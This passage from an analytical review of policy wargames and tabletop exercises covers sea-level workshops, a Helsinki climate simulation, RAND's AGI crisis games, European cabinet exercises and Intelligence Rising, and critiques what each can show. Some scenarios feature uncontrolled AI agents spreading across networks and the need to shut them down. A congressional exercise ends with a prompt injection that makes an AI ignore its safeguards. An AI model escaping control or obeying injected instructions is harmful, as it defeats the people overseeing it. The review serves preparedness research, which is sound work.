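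### London: no decision in 2030

The regional teams adapted these designs freely. Lonsdale and colleagues began by interviewing 25 people from 21 organisations, including government departments, insurers, emergency planners and London's transport systems. They found it very hard to interest the financial sector, industry, port authorities and local politicians, who plan over shorter periods. They gave interviewees a scenario in which a review panel in 2030 had put the chance of a 5-metre rise by 2130 at 30%, and interviewees answered as if they still held their present jobs.

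The workshop lasted a day and was the most formal of the three. Its rules were to stay in role, keep to time and be plausible. In the morning, participants played an advisory group on regional development meeting in 2030, and a member of the project team, playing a climate scientist, presented worrying new evidence about the ice. The participants drew up criteria and picked five options. Over lunch, a control group of researchers and some stakeholders cut these to three: building an outer barrage across the estuary, moving people and businesses out of London, and reshaping the city by letting the water into some areas and protecting others.

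The morning group disagreed and put off the choice, so the control group designed the afternoon around its failure to decide. The date was now 2050, the sea was a metre higher, and a Royal Commission had to agree on a response. Participants' first choices were split about evenly between the barrage and reshaping the city, and second choices gave reshaping a slight lead. Participants rated the barrage as the option most acceptable to the public and least likely to support national sustainability. They rated relocation as the least acceptable to the public and the most likely to support national sustainability.

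Lonsdale and colleagues conclude that a threat like this could lead to policy paralysis, followed by an unplanned response when the water overwhelms the defences. The warning is reasonable, but one morning's play is weak evidence for it. The chair had asked the advisory group to discuss the forecast, possible responses, criteria for judging them and next steps, and a committee with that agenda could end its first meeting undecided without being paralysed.

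The options offered also affected the result. Flood managers normally combine several measures, but the control group kept the choices simple because more flexible options would have made the role play less clear and, the researchers thought, caused more delay. So the vote shows how participants ranked three extreme plans, though they might have preferred a mixture that was not on the list.

### The Rhône delta: wait, then retreat

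The Camargue, a wetland of about 750 square kilometres between the two arms of the Rhône, has 60,000 inhabitants. For *Worst Case Scenario and Stakeholder Group Decision*, Poumadère, Mays and colleagues interviewed 30 experts and local people, then brought 12 of them together for a day. The group included a town councillor, a parish priest, the director of a chemical plant, a hunter and an epidemiologist. They played a committee that the European Commission had asked for advice.

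The study had no control team. Instead, the researchers wrote the possible consequences in advance, with two versions of 2050 (one for a region that had chosen protection, the other for one that had chosen retreat) and three versions of 2130. They also produced newspaper articles from the years in between. Prepared branches save a lot of work on the day, and organisers can check them for errors beforehand. But participants can give an answer that nobody prepared for, as this group did.

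In 2030, when the ice sheet had a 20% chance of collapsing, the group chose to "wait and see". It wanted to halt development, close some zones to housing, study the costs and benefits of protection, and prepare for a possible retreat. The researchers had to fit this mix of measures to one of their two stories about 2050. By then the ice sheet had collapsed, the sea had risen by a metre, and there was an 80% chance that it would keep rising at the same pace. The group now recommended an organised retreat, with strong laws, a solidarity fund and help for people who had to move. Participants joked that the seaside village of Saintes-Maries-de-la-Mer ("of the sea") would become Saintes-Maries-de-la-Terre ("of the land").

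Poumadère and colleagues also sorted every speech by theme. Over the whole day, technology came up in 28 speeches and land-use planning in 29. In the discussion of recommendations, however, land-use planning came up 17 times and technology only 6. The whole-day totals don't show that the group discussed technology at length but mostly set it aside when discussing what to recommend.

Both the French and the British groups put off the main decision in 2030 and acted in 2050, but for different reasons. The British participants could not agree. The French group chose to wait, arguably sensibly, because most of its members agreed that the area had too little economic value to justify strong protection and that a 20% risk called for preparation.

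### What the three regions can and cannot show together

The Dutch session was the least structured. Toth and Hizsnyik describe it as a simplified policy exercise with elements of a focus group and no control team. The participants had been to many workshops, so the moderator only had to tell them that their task was to write a scenario, and they began. They also explored alternative branches without being asked.

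Toth and Hizsnyik call the findings of the three studies rather similar, but say they cannot tell whether the differences come from the regions and their stakes or from the research teams' training and methods. Londoners leaned towards keeping a city on the site and the Camargue group towards leaving, as one would expect for a financial capital and a thinly populated wetland. But the London exercise also had formal rules, a live control group and a vote among three options, none of which the French one had in that form. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to run the same format in two regions or two formats in one region. Lonsdale and colleagues say it would have been interesting to compare several games, but that they did not attempt it.

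The contrast between private interviews and group sessions, mentioned earlier, is a stronger finding because it appeared despite these differences in format. But Toth and Hizsnyik give no figures for it, and other things besides group discussion changed between the interviews and the workshops. Only 12 of the 30 French interviewees took part in the workshop, and in London some participants were colleagues of the interviewees. Workshop participants also received more material, and they made their final choices in a scenario set in 2050, when the sea had already risen by a metre. Any of these differences could change the answers without pressure or persuasion from other participants.

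The French team gave participants the same private questionnaire before and after the workshop, which is the right way to separate these causes. But the questions covered values such as cooperation and respect for authority, and whether the group had shown them. Including a few questions about dikes and retreat both times would have shown how many participants had changed their minds about the decision itself. Until someone collects such answers, organisers should report interview and group results separately, because a report based only on the workshops would have left out a quite different set of views.

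### Helsinki: an urgent choice and its later consequences

The Atlantis groups made decisions about the far future under little immediate pressure. *A simulation exercise for incorporating long-term path dependencies in urgent decision-making* (Järvensivu, Räisänen and Hukkinen, 2021) describes an exercise that linked an urgent decision to its effects nearly two decades later. The 14 players were the people who would handle a real crisis in Helsinki, namely the mayor, four deputy mayors, two party leaders and seven senior officials.

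The exercise began with a short film about 2022, after which the players chose one of three climate strategies for the city's energy and transport. They could encourage competition, impose tighter restrictions and penalties, or invest in low-carbon technology. Their choice determined which film they saw about 2030, and a second choice from three options determined the film about 2040. There were nine possible routes, and the players saw only their own. After the 2040 film, they had no more choices to make. They discussed the main problems of the world they had reached and, in a short piece of backcasting, what should have happened differently since 2020.

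Järvensivu and colleagues kept the scenario mild because their trial runs had suggested that in a dramatic emergency the politicians would turn to the city's crisis protocols and leave the hard decisions to officials. Many of the players had been through exercises before, nearly all of them so extreme that normal experience and resources were of little use. Several came to see the value of a milder scenario.

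The format did help at least one player notice a problem with the group's early choices. They had cut emissions sharply but done great economic and social harm, leaving the city with little capacity to invest in further cuts. The player said that Helsinki might have to rethink how growth and emissions affect each other, and some others agreed before the conversation moved on. The game's outcome is useful as a prompt for thought but not as evidence about the policy, because the researchers wrote the consequences themselves, partly from scientific studies and partly from speculation.

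The politicians complained that the options were too narrow and cautious, and that they could play "too easily" without worrying about the media, their party allies or re-election. The researchers had planned four hours, but the mayor finished in two and a half. Nobody explored the alternative routes the researchers had prepared. Seeing one of them would have helped the players tell which problems in 2040 came from their own choices and which they would have faced anyway.

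### Matching the design to the decision

None of these studies tested the designs against each other, so the choice between them depends on argument more than evidence.

The ticking-clock design best suits a fast crisis, such as AI agents bringing down a payment system. Its main weakness in the sea-level study was that minutes had to represent years. In a crisis that lasts an afternoon, one minute of play can represent one minute of the emergency, and a group that runs out of time fails much as a real one would. Organisers should still give newcomers a practice round before the clock starts.

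A scenario with a slow build-up, in which warnings accumulate and each one is easy to dismiss, should use classic turns. Organisers mainly need to observe when participants decide they have seen enough, and participants have to live with the consequences of having waited. Organisers should record the probability they announce at each turn, because a group that waits at 20% may act at 40%. They should also reserve time for branch exploration. If they cannot recruit a control team, they can prepare branches as the French team did, including one for a group that postpones the decision.

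When a choice is irreversible, participants should play through the period in which people make it several times. Before the first round, each participant should privately write down what they would do, since later rounds will change their answer. Replay alone would not show the long-term results, so the session should end with a jump forward in time, as in Helsinki, ideally down two different branches. Backcasting works well as preparation. An hour spent working backwards from each possible outcome gives the latest date at which each option is still open, and the organisers can then set the exercise shortly before the earliest of those dates.

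## Simulated crisis meetings with officials

The sea-level groups planned across decades, but a cabinet might have only an afternoon to respond to an AI emergency. RAND simulates such emergency meetings using a format it first developed for exercises about nuclear weapons. In *"The Day After..." Study*, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) reported on exercises for the US Air Force in which teams read that somebody had used nuclear weapons against the United States, an ally or a third country, and had to work out a policy response.

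RAND soon applied the format to computer networks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an exercise about cyberattacks during a conflict with Iran, set around the year 2000. Senior security officials and people from the telecommunications and computer industries played it six times between January and June 1995, and the researchers revised it as they went. The researchers looked for a consensus on how serious the threat was and did not find one, but they did find schools of thought. For example, some participants were willing to mix domestic policing with foreign intelligence to catch an attacker, while others strongly opposed it. Knowing about such disagreements can help a government facing a new danger. The AI version of the format still identifies them, and it also produces lists of things the players wished they had.

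### Two hours and two turns

A run of Infinite Potential, RAND's AI series, lasts two hours and usually has ten to sixteen players. In most of the American scenarios, they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President on security, and a facilitator chairs the meeting as the National Security Advisor. The role-play is light. For example, someone playing the Treasury Secretary speaks for the Treasury's interests but may depart from them, and doesn't have to imitate any real Secretary.

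In each turn, an expert briefs the players, and the facilitator then leads a discussion of the options, including courses of action that the players' fictional staffs have prepared. RAND writes the scenario for both turns in advance, so even a group that wants every suspect data centre cut off in the first turn will hear in the second that the crisis has changed, usually for the worse.

Players do not prepare in advance. They assume that technology, politics and known weaknesses will be much the same in 12 to 18 months as they are today, except where the scenario specifies a change, so officials can rely on what they already know about their own departments.

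Smith and colleagues justify the focus on crises by arguing that, because the effects of AGI are so uncertain, the American government will probably react to one incident after another rather than rely mainly on policies made in advance. If they are right, contingency plans are worth working on. But a meeting that starts after the attack will mostly produce tools for responding to attacks. Only some runs include backcasting, which could address how to prevent them.

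The notetaker records what players ask for and what their discussion implies they need. If players want to know how a shutdown would affect the economy and nobody can answer, the notetaker may list a need for economic analysis that no player requested. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes across runs.

Team member Girven said the team had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios by late 2025, with more than 1,400 hours of play, which works out at about 13 players a run. He described the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

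### Robot Insurgency: how advice depended on the culprit

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The first briefing reports similar attacks around the world but does not reveal who was responsible. All four groups spent time on that question because so much of their advice depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | Part for China |
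|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Uncontrolled AI agents | Lock down networks quickly, across borders, to stop the agents spreading | Necessary partner |

The government could not do all of this at once, because Beijing would be unlikely to help search Chinese networks for rogue software if the government mobilised its forces around Taiwan. Players in all four runs therefore suggested investing in the ability to trace an AI-enabled attack quickly. They also wanted to know whether an attack was deliberate, since an AI agent might have caused the damage by accident.

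No group learned that China was the attacker, so the first row of the table records what players said they would do if it were. People often act more or less boldly against a confirmed enemy than they say they would against a hypothetical one, and the exercise cannot show which applies here. The players did say that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, which is worrying because they did not yet know who the attacker was.

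They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses. These were to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications, to isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and to plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The term is a little generous, because these measures still have drawbacks. Isolating a data centre could cut hospitals off from their records, for example, and players admitted that they could not estimate the economic and social side effects of their emergency actions.

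Shutting systems down was the most popular idea, but players trusted it least. In all four runs they doubted that the government could manage a large shutdown. They wanted to switch off only the riskiest machines but did not know which those were, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. Many of the robots would be imports, so foreign manufacturers would have to cooperate. Some players thought shutdown switches would have to be physical parts of the machines.

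Molander and colleagues report that the players in 1995, by contrast, broadly agreed that dramatic steps such as shutting down an infrastructure would not work as a defence. The threat has changed since then, and an AI agent that copies itself between machines is a better reason to switch them off. But the script may also explain the difference, because in RAND's summary of the first turn the government is already considering a shutdown of digital systems "to contain AI agents". The later players' interest in a shutdown is therefore weak evidence of what officials would think of unprompted. Their objections to it are more informative, since the players seem to have raised those themselves.

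In the second turn, once the AI agents had been identified, every group wanted to strike back at them but did not know how. Suggestions ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Every group also wanted to set up a back channel with China on rogue AI before any crisis. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but could not agree on what the public should do. Some players wanted ordinary people to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes might wreck the equipment needed to end the crisis.

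One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. If so, the coordination with companies and allies that all four groups recommended would have to take place over lines the AI controlled. Ranking the points by how many runs raised them would put this one near the bottom, although most of the other recommendations depend on it.

### Who sat at the table

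Smith and colleagues give the make-up of each group, which few reports on AI exercises do in such detail.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
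| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Of the 50 players, 17 had worked in government, and 11 of those 17 were in the fourth run. The third run had one official and nine junior analysts. When groups this different all ask for the same thing, such as a back channel to China, the request probably does not depend on government experience.

The report is harder to use where the runs differ, because it states whether a point came up in one run or two, but not which ones. The warning about telecommunications could have come from eleven people with government experience or from a group of junior analysts. Either group might be right, but a minister would want to know which one gave the warning.

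RAND first looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy. It then added agencies that AGI might affect, people recommended by invitees or RAND's own AI specialists, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. The officials came from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies, and the team deliberately mixed technical and non-technical people. This recruitment favours people who already think an AI crisis is worth a two-hour meeting. A real committee would include some who don't, and they would probably spend longer on whether the AI explanation was true.

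Smith and colleagues made small changes between runs, including to the courses of action, but do not list these changes. Changing the options matters more than adding a detail to the story, because players tend to discuss the options in front of them. Four runs are too few to separate the effect of the options from that of the players.

### Disagreements the script leaves open

All four Robot Insurgency groups ended up wanting to work with China, but players in another RAND scenario split over whether to do so. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of a scenario in which American intelligence learns that China's Communist Party plans to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct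 support.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about how long the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage. Those who expected a large advantage were more willing to bypass normal government procedures, and their sense of how much time was left depended on what they meant by AGI.

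The difference from Robot Insurgency probably comes more from the scripts than from the players. In Robot Insurgency, the briefer announces in the second turn that AI agents are loose and nobody controls them, which settles the question that divides people in Two Moonshots. Organisers can reasonably settle that question in the script if they want to know what a government would need in an AI emergency. To learn how officials weigh rivalry against safety, they have to leave it open, and it would help to ask each player privately beforehand what AGI means and how long a lead would last.

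*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed by AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Participants had to judge whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or transforms them, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their top priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. That would be useful in any pandemic, which is a good reason to pay for it, but it also means we can learn little about AI from the most popular recommendation.

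### The larger series of 2026

Two of the 2026 reports each cover 26 games. In one report's games, AI advances faster than governance, and players must prepare for a period when technical control, economic stability and public trust in institutions might collapse. RAND ran those games between June 2025 and February 2026 using five scenarios. Two are about energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean peninsula, and the other three are called Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society.

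The other report, RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, covers games from April 2025 to May 2026. Its two scenarios are Economic Crisis and, again, Business and Civil Society. Because the reports share a scenario and their dates overlap, some games may appear in both, and the number of separate games could be well below 52.

In nearly all the economic games, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining schemes and unemployment systems could respond. They also warned that if output grows while employment falls, income tax will bring in less just as more people need public support. They worried that a few AI companies might become powerful enough to resist oversight. They found no good answer to the American dilemma over China, since adopting AI rapidly could cause unrest at home and adopting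 it slowly could mean losing ground abroad.

RAND had built economic disruption by AI into the games, so the agreement on job losses is not a forecast. The proposals are more useful because they are specific enough to check. In one, the legislature approves emergency spending powers in advance, and they take effect when job losses pass a set level. Economists could work out what level would have triggered the powers in past recessions, and whether the money would have arrived in time.

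These games also had a wider range of players than Robot Insurgency did, including business and civil-society leaders from the United States, Europe and Asia. RAND used an internal AI tool to synthesise the notes, then reviewed the results for accuracy and completeness. The review matters because a tool that summarises common themes could easily drop an objection only one player raised.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers the seven games about Chinese influence campaigns and attacks on AI infrastructure. Players were slow to name a culprit because they struggled to tell protest from foreign influence, and a computer intrusion from the start of a physical attack. They also noticed that state and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

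According to RAND, players found that hostile messages succeeded because their audience already distrusted the government and AI firms, not because the messages were convincing. The exercise could not show this, because RAND had written the Chinese campaign into the scenario and the players were acting as policymakers, so nobody observed how the public reacted to any message. The finding may well be true, and researchers could test it by showing such messages to people with different levels of trust.

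### Cabinets in Germany, the Netherlands and France

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each of three countries, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec AI research institute, partly to give officials practice with the risks described in the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

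In the scenario, criminals are using an advanced AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government has funded and publicly backed the company that makes it. To act against the company, ministers would have to admit their own failure and damage a national asset. They also have no independent way to judge how dangerous the model is, so they depend on the company's assessment.

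In the second turn, a competitor appears with an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, and which has few safety limits. Any influence the government had over the first company is now of little use. This design is clever because a group that relied on pressuring one company discovers the weakness of its plan in the same session.

Participants spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine security problem, and afterwards wanted thresholds agreed in advance. A threshold might be a number of hospitals offline, or a number of attacks in a week that investigators trace to the same model. They also wanted a review of how exposed their infrastructure was, and a way to get information from AI developers, with public funding and procurement as leverage. They disagreed about whether to keep intelligence within a small circle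 of trusted allies or share it widely, possibly even with adversaries.

Shamir and colleagues also report that participants judged specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. The participants were experienced, but the exercise did not test their judgement, because no hospital or bank received the advice.

Several of these requests match the American ones, including those for independent technical expertise and better knowledge of which infrastructure is vulnerable. Officials in four countries asked for the same things, which is some evidence that the gaps are real. The evidence would be stronger if the exercises had been less alike. RAND or its European branch helped run them all in the same format, and both FlowGPT and Robot Insurgency are about cyberattacks. An exercise run by another organisation on a different kind of crisis,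 such as a failure of AI in the financial markets, would be a better check.

### From a list of gaps to a tested plan

Some of the gaps are old. In a 1995 exercise, the organisers suggested a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a basic set of systems, procedures and laws that would keep the country running through a cyberattack. The players liked the idea but were unsure how to achieve it. Thirty years later, all four Robot Insurgency groups asked for backup systems for critical infrastructure. Perhaps successive governments failed to build enough of them, or perhaps any group that faces a network crisis for two hours will ask for backups, better intelligence and a plan, whatever the government already has.

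Later runs could test this by giving players what they asked for. Smith and colleagues propose runs in which players might be able to trace the attack quickly, or might face the same attack after investment in stronger infrastructure. Suppose half the groups learn in the first turn that AI agents are very probably responsible. If those groups contact Beijing within minutes while the others argue about Taiwan, a tracing capability looks valuable. If they argue for just as long because they don't trust the evidence, the money might be better spent on making the evidence credible.

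RAND also plans to give players a finished playbook and ask them to criticise it, which would bring the format closer to what Bartels calls an evaluation game. This should be good at finding steps that no agency has the authority to carry out, but it would be much worse at showing whether the plan works. The usual Day After session has no team playing China, the AI company or the AI agents, so no opponent adapts to what the players do. If the players decide to isolate the infected data centres, for example, nobody has the job of finding a way round it.

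### An AI as the opponent

An exercise for members of the US Congress in July 2026, separate from RAND's series, did have an opponent. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* says that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, hosted it, and that members and staff of the House committees on homeland security and on China took part. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, members played officials and advisers defending the country against attacks simulated by an AI agent, which was trained on academic research and public documents about American and Chinese cyber strategy.

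The scenario begins in the summer of 2027 with a huge Chinese military exercise around Taiwan, which might be a show of force, a blockade or the start of an invasion. Suspected Chinese hackers then attack American ports, railways and airports. Some attacks cause immediate disruption, and others seem meant to preserve access for later. Members had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the private companies that run them, and whether moving American forces would deter China or make matters worse. The attacks include stolen passwords, interference with logistics systems, misinformation and, at the end, a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads to make the system ignore its safeguards.

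With an AI opponent, organisers can run the exercise many times with different groups, without needing a team of China specialists for every session. But the agent is a program trained on public documents, and its moves may be quite different from Beijing's. It is also unclear how much the agent adapted to the members' decisions. Representative Michael McCaul, who led the members, spoke afterwards about how agents respond to decisions, but the summary that reporters received before play already described the attacks, including the final one.

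The committee asked reporters to leave before play began so that members could speak more freely. That was reasonable, but it left the public with only a press release and McCaul's own remarks. Before the game, he told participants that cyber would always lead in a physical war and that China was only three to five months behind in AI. Afterwards, he said that Taiwan was ill-prepared for a cyber conflict and that the United States might consider including cyber weapons in its military sales to other countries. Without a record of what the members decided, outsiders cannot tell whether the game changed anyone's mind or who judged whether the members' defences had worked.

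## Competing teams and a referee

In a game with competing teams, each team pursues its own interests, and a referee decides what happens when their plans conflict. RAND's crisis meetings usually have no opposing team.

The best-documented AI game of this kind is Intelligence Rising, which grew out of a three-person role-play in Oxford in 2017 and had hardly any rules for its first two years. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes games in which players chose their own roles and did whatever they could think of, while a facilitator acted as referee and told them the results. The games covered espionage, unemployment, social robots and religion, but they varied so much that the designers found it hard to identify patterns. The designers therefore fixed the teams, the resources and the path that AI research could take. This made games easier to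 compare, but it also meant a pattern might come from the rules rather than the players.

### How Intelligence Rising works

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules used in 43 games that three of the designers refereed between September 2020 and July 2024. The four teams are usually the American government, the Chinese government, an American company such as Alphabet and a Chinese one such as Tencent. Each turn covers two years of the story and takes about half an hour, and a whole game takes about four hours.

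The teams first negotiate. Each then commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and the referee resolves all the moves together. Every team gets two "policy actions" a turn, which can be anything from subsidising chip factories to blockading Taiwan, so a government that uses both to try to win an election has none left for a treaty. Teams may keep some moves secret, and the referee tells them the results of those moves privately.

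Each team also assigns its researchers to projects on a technology tree, a chart in which each advance opens up the next. One branch covers language and understanding of the world, and the other covers systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. New technologies lead to products that earn money, capabilities such as automated propaganda, and "concerns", which are harmful side effects that teams can use actions to reduce. At the top of the tree are AGI, which in this game means an AI agent with its own goals, and "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), a less agent-like alternative.

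The referee tracks global stability and each team's military power, political power, cyber power and budget. According to the game's introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a team wins if it safely develops AGI or CAIS, or if one of its four resources stays three points above every other team's for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if a team develops AGI or CAIS without adequate safety measures.

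### One turn from moves to outcome

The following turn, set in 2029 and 2030, is an invented example, but two of its dice rules are real. A five or a six on a six-sided die counts as a success, and in the early version of the game a research project got one die for each unit of "talent" a team assigned to it. The other numbers are made up.

| Team | First action | Second action | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
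| American government | Proposes a treaty on safety testing | Offers visas to AI researchers | Safety |
| Chinese government | Joins the treaty | Secretly tries to steal Alphabet's research, using four points of cyber power | Safety |
| Alphabet | Joins the treaty | Secretly improves its computer security | The next language technology, with three units of talent |
| Tencent | Joins the treaty | Recruits researchers | A product to raise money |

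The treaty needs no dice roll because all four teams have agreed to it, though they have not agreed on any inspections. Alphabet rolls three dice for its research and needs at least one success, which has a probability of 1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27, or about 70%. It rolls 2, 4 and 6, so the project succeeds.

The referee has no ready-made rule for the theft. She decides that four points of cyber power give China four dice and that, because Alphabet has improved its security, China needs two successes. The chance of at least two is 33/81, or about 41%. China rolls 1, 3, 5 and 6 and gets the research.

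Alphabet's new technology also makes automated propaganda possible. No team used an action to counter it, so the referee lowers global stability from 7 to 6. She announces the treaty, Alphabet's breakthrough and the spread of propaganda, and privately tells China's players that they now have the breakthrough too. Alphabet's team starts the next turn believing it is two years ahead, and may decide to use some of that lead to work on safety.

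China's chance would have been 80% if the referee had required one success and 11% if she had required three, so her ruling mattered at least as much as most of the players' choices.

### Ways of deciding what happens

Wargamers have argued about how much freedom to give the referee since the nineteenth century. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) recounts that wargames of the 1820s settled moves with tables and dice, but by the 1870s many umpires were using their own judgement because the rules were too slow. Wargamers still use both approaches.

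| Method | How it settles the theft | What can distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | The referee considers Alphabet's security and rules that the theft works or fails | The referee's own picture of the world |
| Fixed rules | Four points of cyber power against a defended target always need two successes | The rule-writer's assumptions, and players who learn to exploit them |
| Rules with discretion | The rules suggest two successes, and the referee may change this for a stated reason | A smaller dose of both problems above |
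| Matrix game | China's player gives reasons why the theft would work, others give reasons why it would fail, and the group or a referee sets the odds | Persuasive players and assumptions that the whole group shares |

Expert judgement is the best way to handle unexpected moves, such as nationalising a company or bribing its engineers. But Avin and colleagues acknowledge that results in their early games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". A referee who thinks AI companies have poor security will let most thefts succeed, and players will leave worried about security.

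Fixed rules produce the same ruling every time, but they can also reward exaggeration. Under the fixed rule Epstein tested, a player states the odds that an action will succeed and lists reasons for and against, and these set the number needed on a 20-sided die. If the reasons for outnumber those against, each extra one normally adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success, up to a total of 15, however weak the reasons are. A player who overstates the odds and pads the list of reasons in favour will succeed more often than an honest one.

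Organisers can add dice to any of these methods to let unlikely things happen, which a referee who always picks the most probable result would never allow. But the ending of a single game then depends partly on luck, so organisers should be careful about drawing lessons from who won.

Matrix games use the knowledge of everyone in the room. In one version, which Epstein takes from a handbook by the wargamer Tom Mouat, all participants write down their estimates of an action's chance of success and reveal them at the same time. The organisers use the median as the chance of success and record the spread. Suppose five players put the chance of the theft succeeding at 20%, 30%, 40%, 70% and 80%. The median is 40%, but the wide spread shows that the players disagree about how well AI companies protect their research. For organisers who want to learn what stakeholders think, this disagreement may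 be more useful than the result of the theft.

Epstein also tested how much the choice of refereeing method matters. He took 378 player actions from nine games about AI agents that broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had AI systems referee them again with the same dice rolls. Compared with fixed rules, a referee that could adjust the rules changed about 5% of the results, and one with full discretion changed about 12%. A panel of four changed 40 results, but total successes rose only from 271 to 279 because most of the changes cancelled out.

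An organiser who checks only whether a referee is too generous could therefore miss a serious problem. Two referees might let the same number of actions succeed, but if one lets the treaty succeed and the other lets the theft succeed, the games will go in very different directions. AI referees were also less consistent when they ruled freely. When the same referee ruled on the same actions again, it changed 14 to 16% of the results, compared with 3 to 6% when it started from the rules.

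Human referees may be more or less consistent than this. The players' moves also came from a script, so the test could not show how a changed ruling affects what people do next. The study has not yet been peer reviewed. Organisers can still easily repeat the check by giving a second referee the log of a finished game, with the same dice rolls, and counting how many rulings differ. They can also publish how many rulings each conclusion depends on, which was only 15 for one finding from the Hugging Face exercise.

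### What the referees saw in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues base their findings on almost 200 hours of play. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about or work on AI risk. Existing groups arranged the other 38. These groups included university classes, think tanks, student societies, four AI companies and two insurers. In at least 25 games, most players either worked in AI development or governance or were training to. The list of groups includes no government departments, though it classes three games as "other".

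The players' behaviour fell into several patterns, but the rules contributed to each of them.

| Pattern | What players did | What the game supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Companies poached researchers and pushed towards the most advanced AI | A win for safely developing AGI or CAIS |
| Espionage | Governments and companies stole research, often late in the game | Secret actions, and a win for a large lead in cyber power |
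| National blocs | China's two teams often sat together and planned as one | One government and at least one company from each country |
| Reactive governments | Ministers dealt with misinformation while companies were automating jobs | Harms that appear after the technology that causes them |
| Fragile agreements | At least one signatory usually broke an agreement to slow down | In some games, a secret question to each signatory about whether it would comply |

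The blocs are fairly good evidence of how the players saw the world, because the facilitators had presented the Chinese government and company as separate teams and never told them to work together. The governments' slowness is weaker evidence, because the designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. Players could have acted early, and mostly did not, but they were amateurs at governing and had only two actions a turn.

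In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which brought research on AI regulation into the game much as the technology tree had brought in AI research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the games that used it out of the study. Comparing those games with the earlier ones would help show whether the government teams had lacked good ideas or been unwilling to use them.

Another finding came largely from the referees' rulings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that China gained an advantage because it could nationalise its AI companies more easily than the United States could. But when an American team tried to nationalise a company, the referee made it pass extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. That is probably realistic, but the designers already believed it, so the games cannot confirm it.

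No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety worries, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost all games. Many of the players knew a lot about AI safety and had spent the game talking about it. Some teams did pause earlier, before anyone had reached AGI or CAIS, and those games tended to end better. The difference suggests that people find it easier to give something up while it is still distant, though players may also have been reluctant to delay at the end because they would miss the climax of the game.

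The study has serious limits, many of which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. Written game records exist for only 17 of the 43 games, supplemented by reports to clients for about a quarter of them. For the rest, the findings depend on the referees' memories, and a nuclear exchange is easier to remember than an uneventful game. The study usually gives frequencies in phrases such as "quite a few games" rather than numbers. The three referees had also designed the game, talked regularly about how to run it, and helped to write the study. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, led the discussion in which they compared their notes, and each referee wrote a list of observations before hearing the others'. This reduced their influence on one another that day, but it could not remove the influence of their years of shared experience.

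The referees' conclusions about China need particular caution because the players were mostly Europeans and Americans, many of whom felt less comfortable in Chinese roles. The referees found that players usually portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one. The referees also say the games made them more willing to accept China winning the race if it guaranteed other countries' autonomy. But the games show how Western players imagine Chinese leaders, which is a poor basis for predicting what those leaders would do.

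### Exploring futures and warning people about them

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the game is meant to explore plausible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risks. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, likewise describes the game as meant to make transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible and to teach lessons from research on AI governance. It also lists studying how the players think as an aim.

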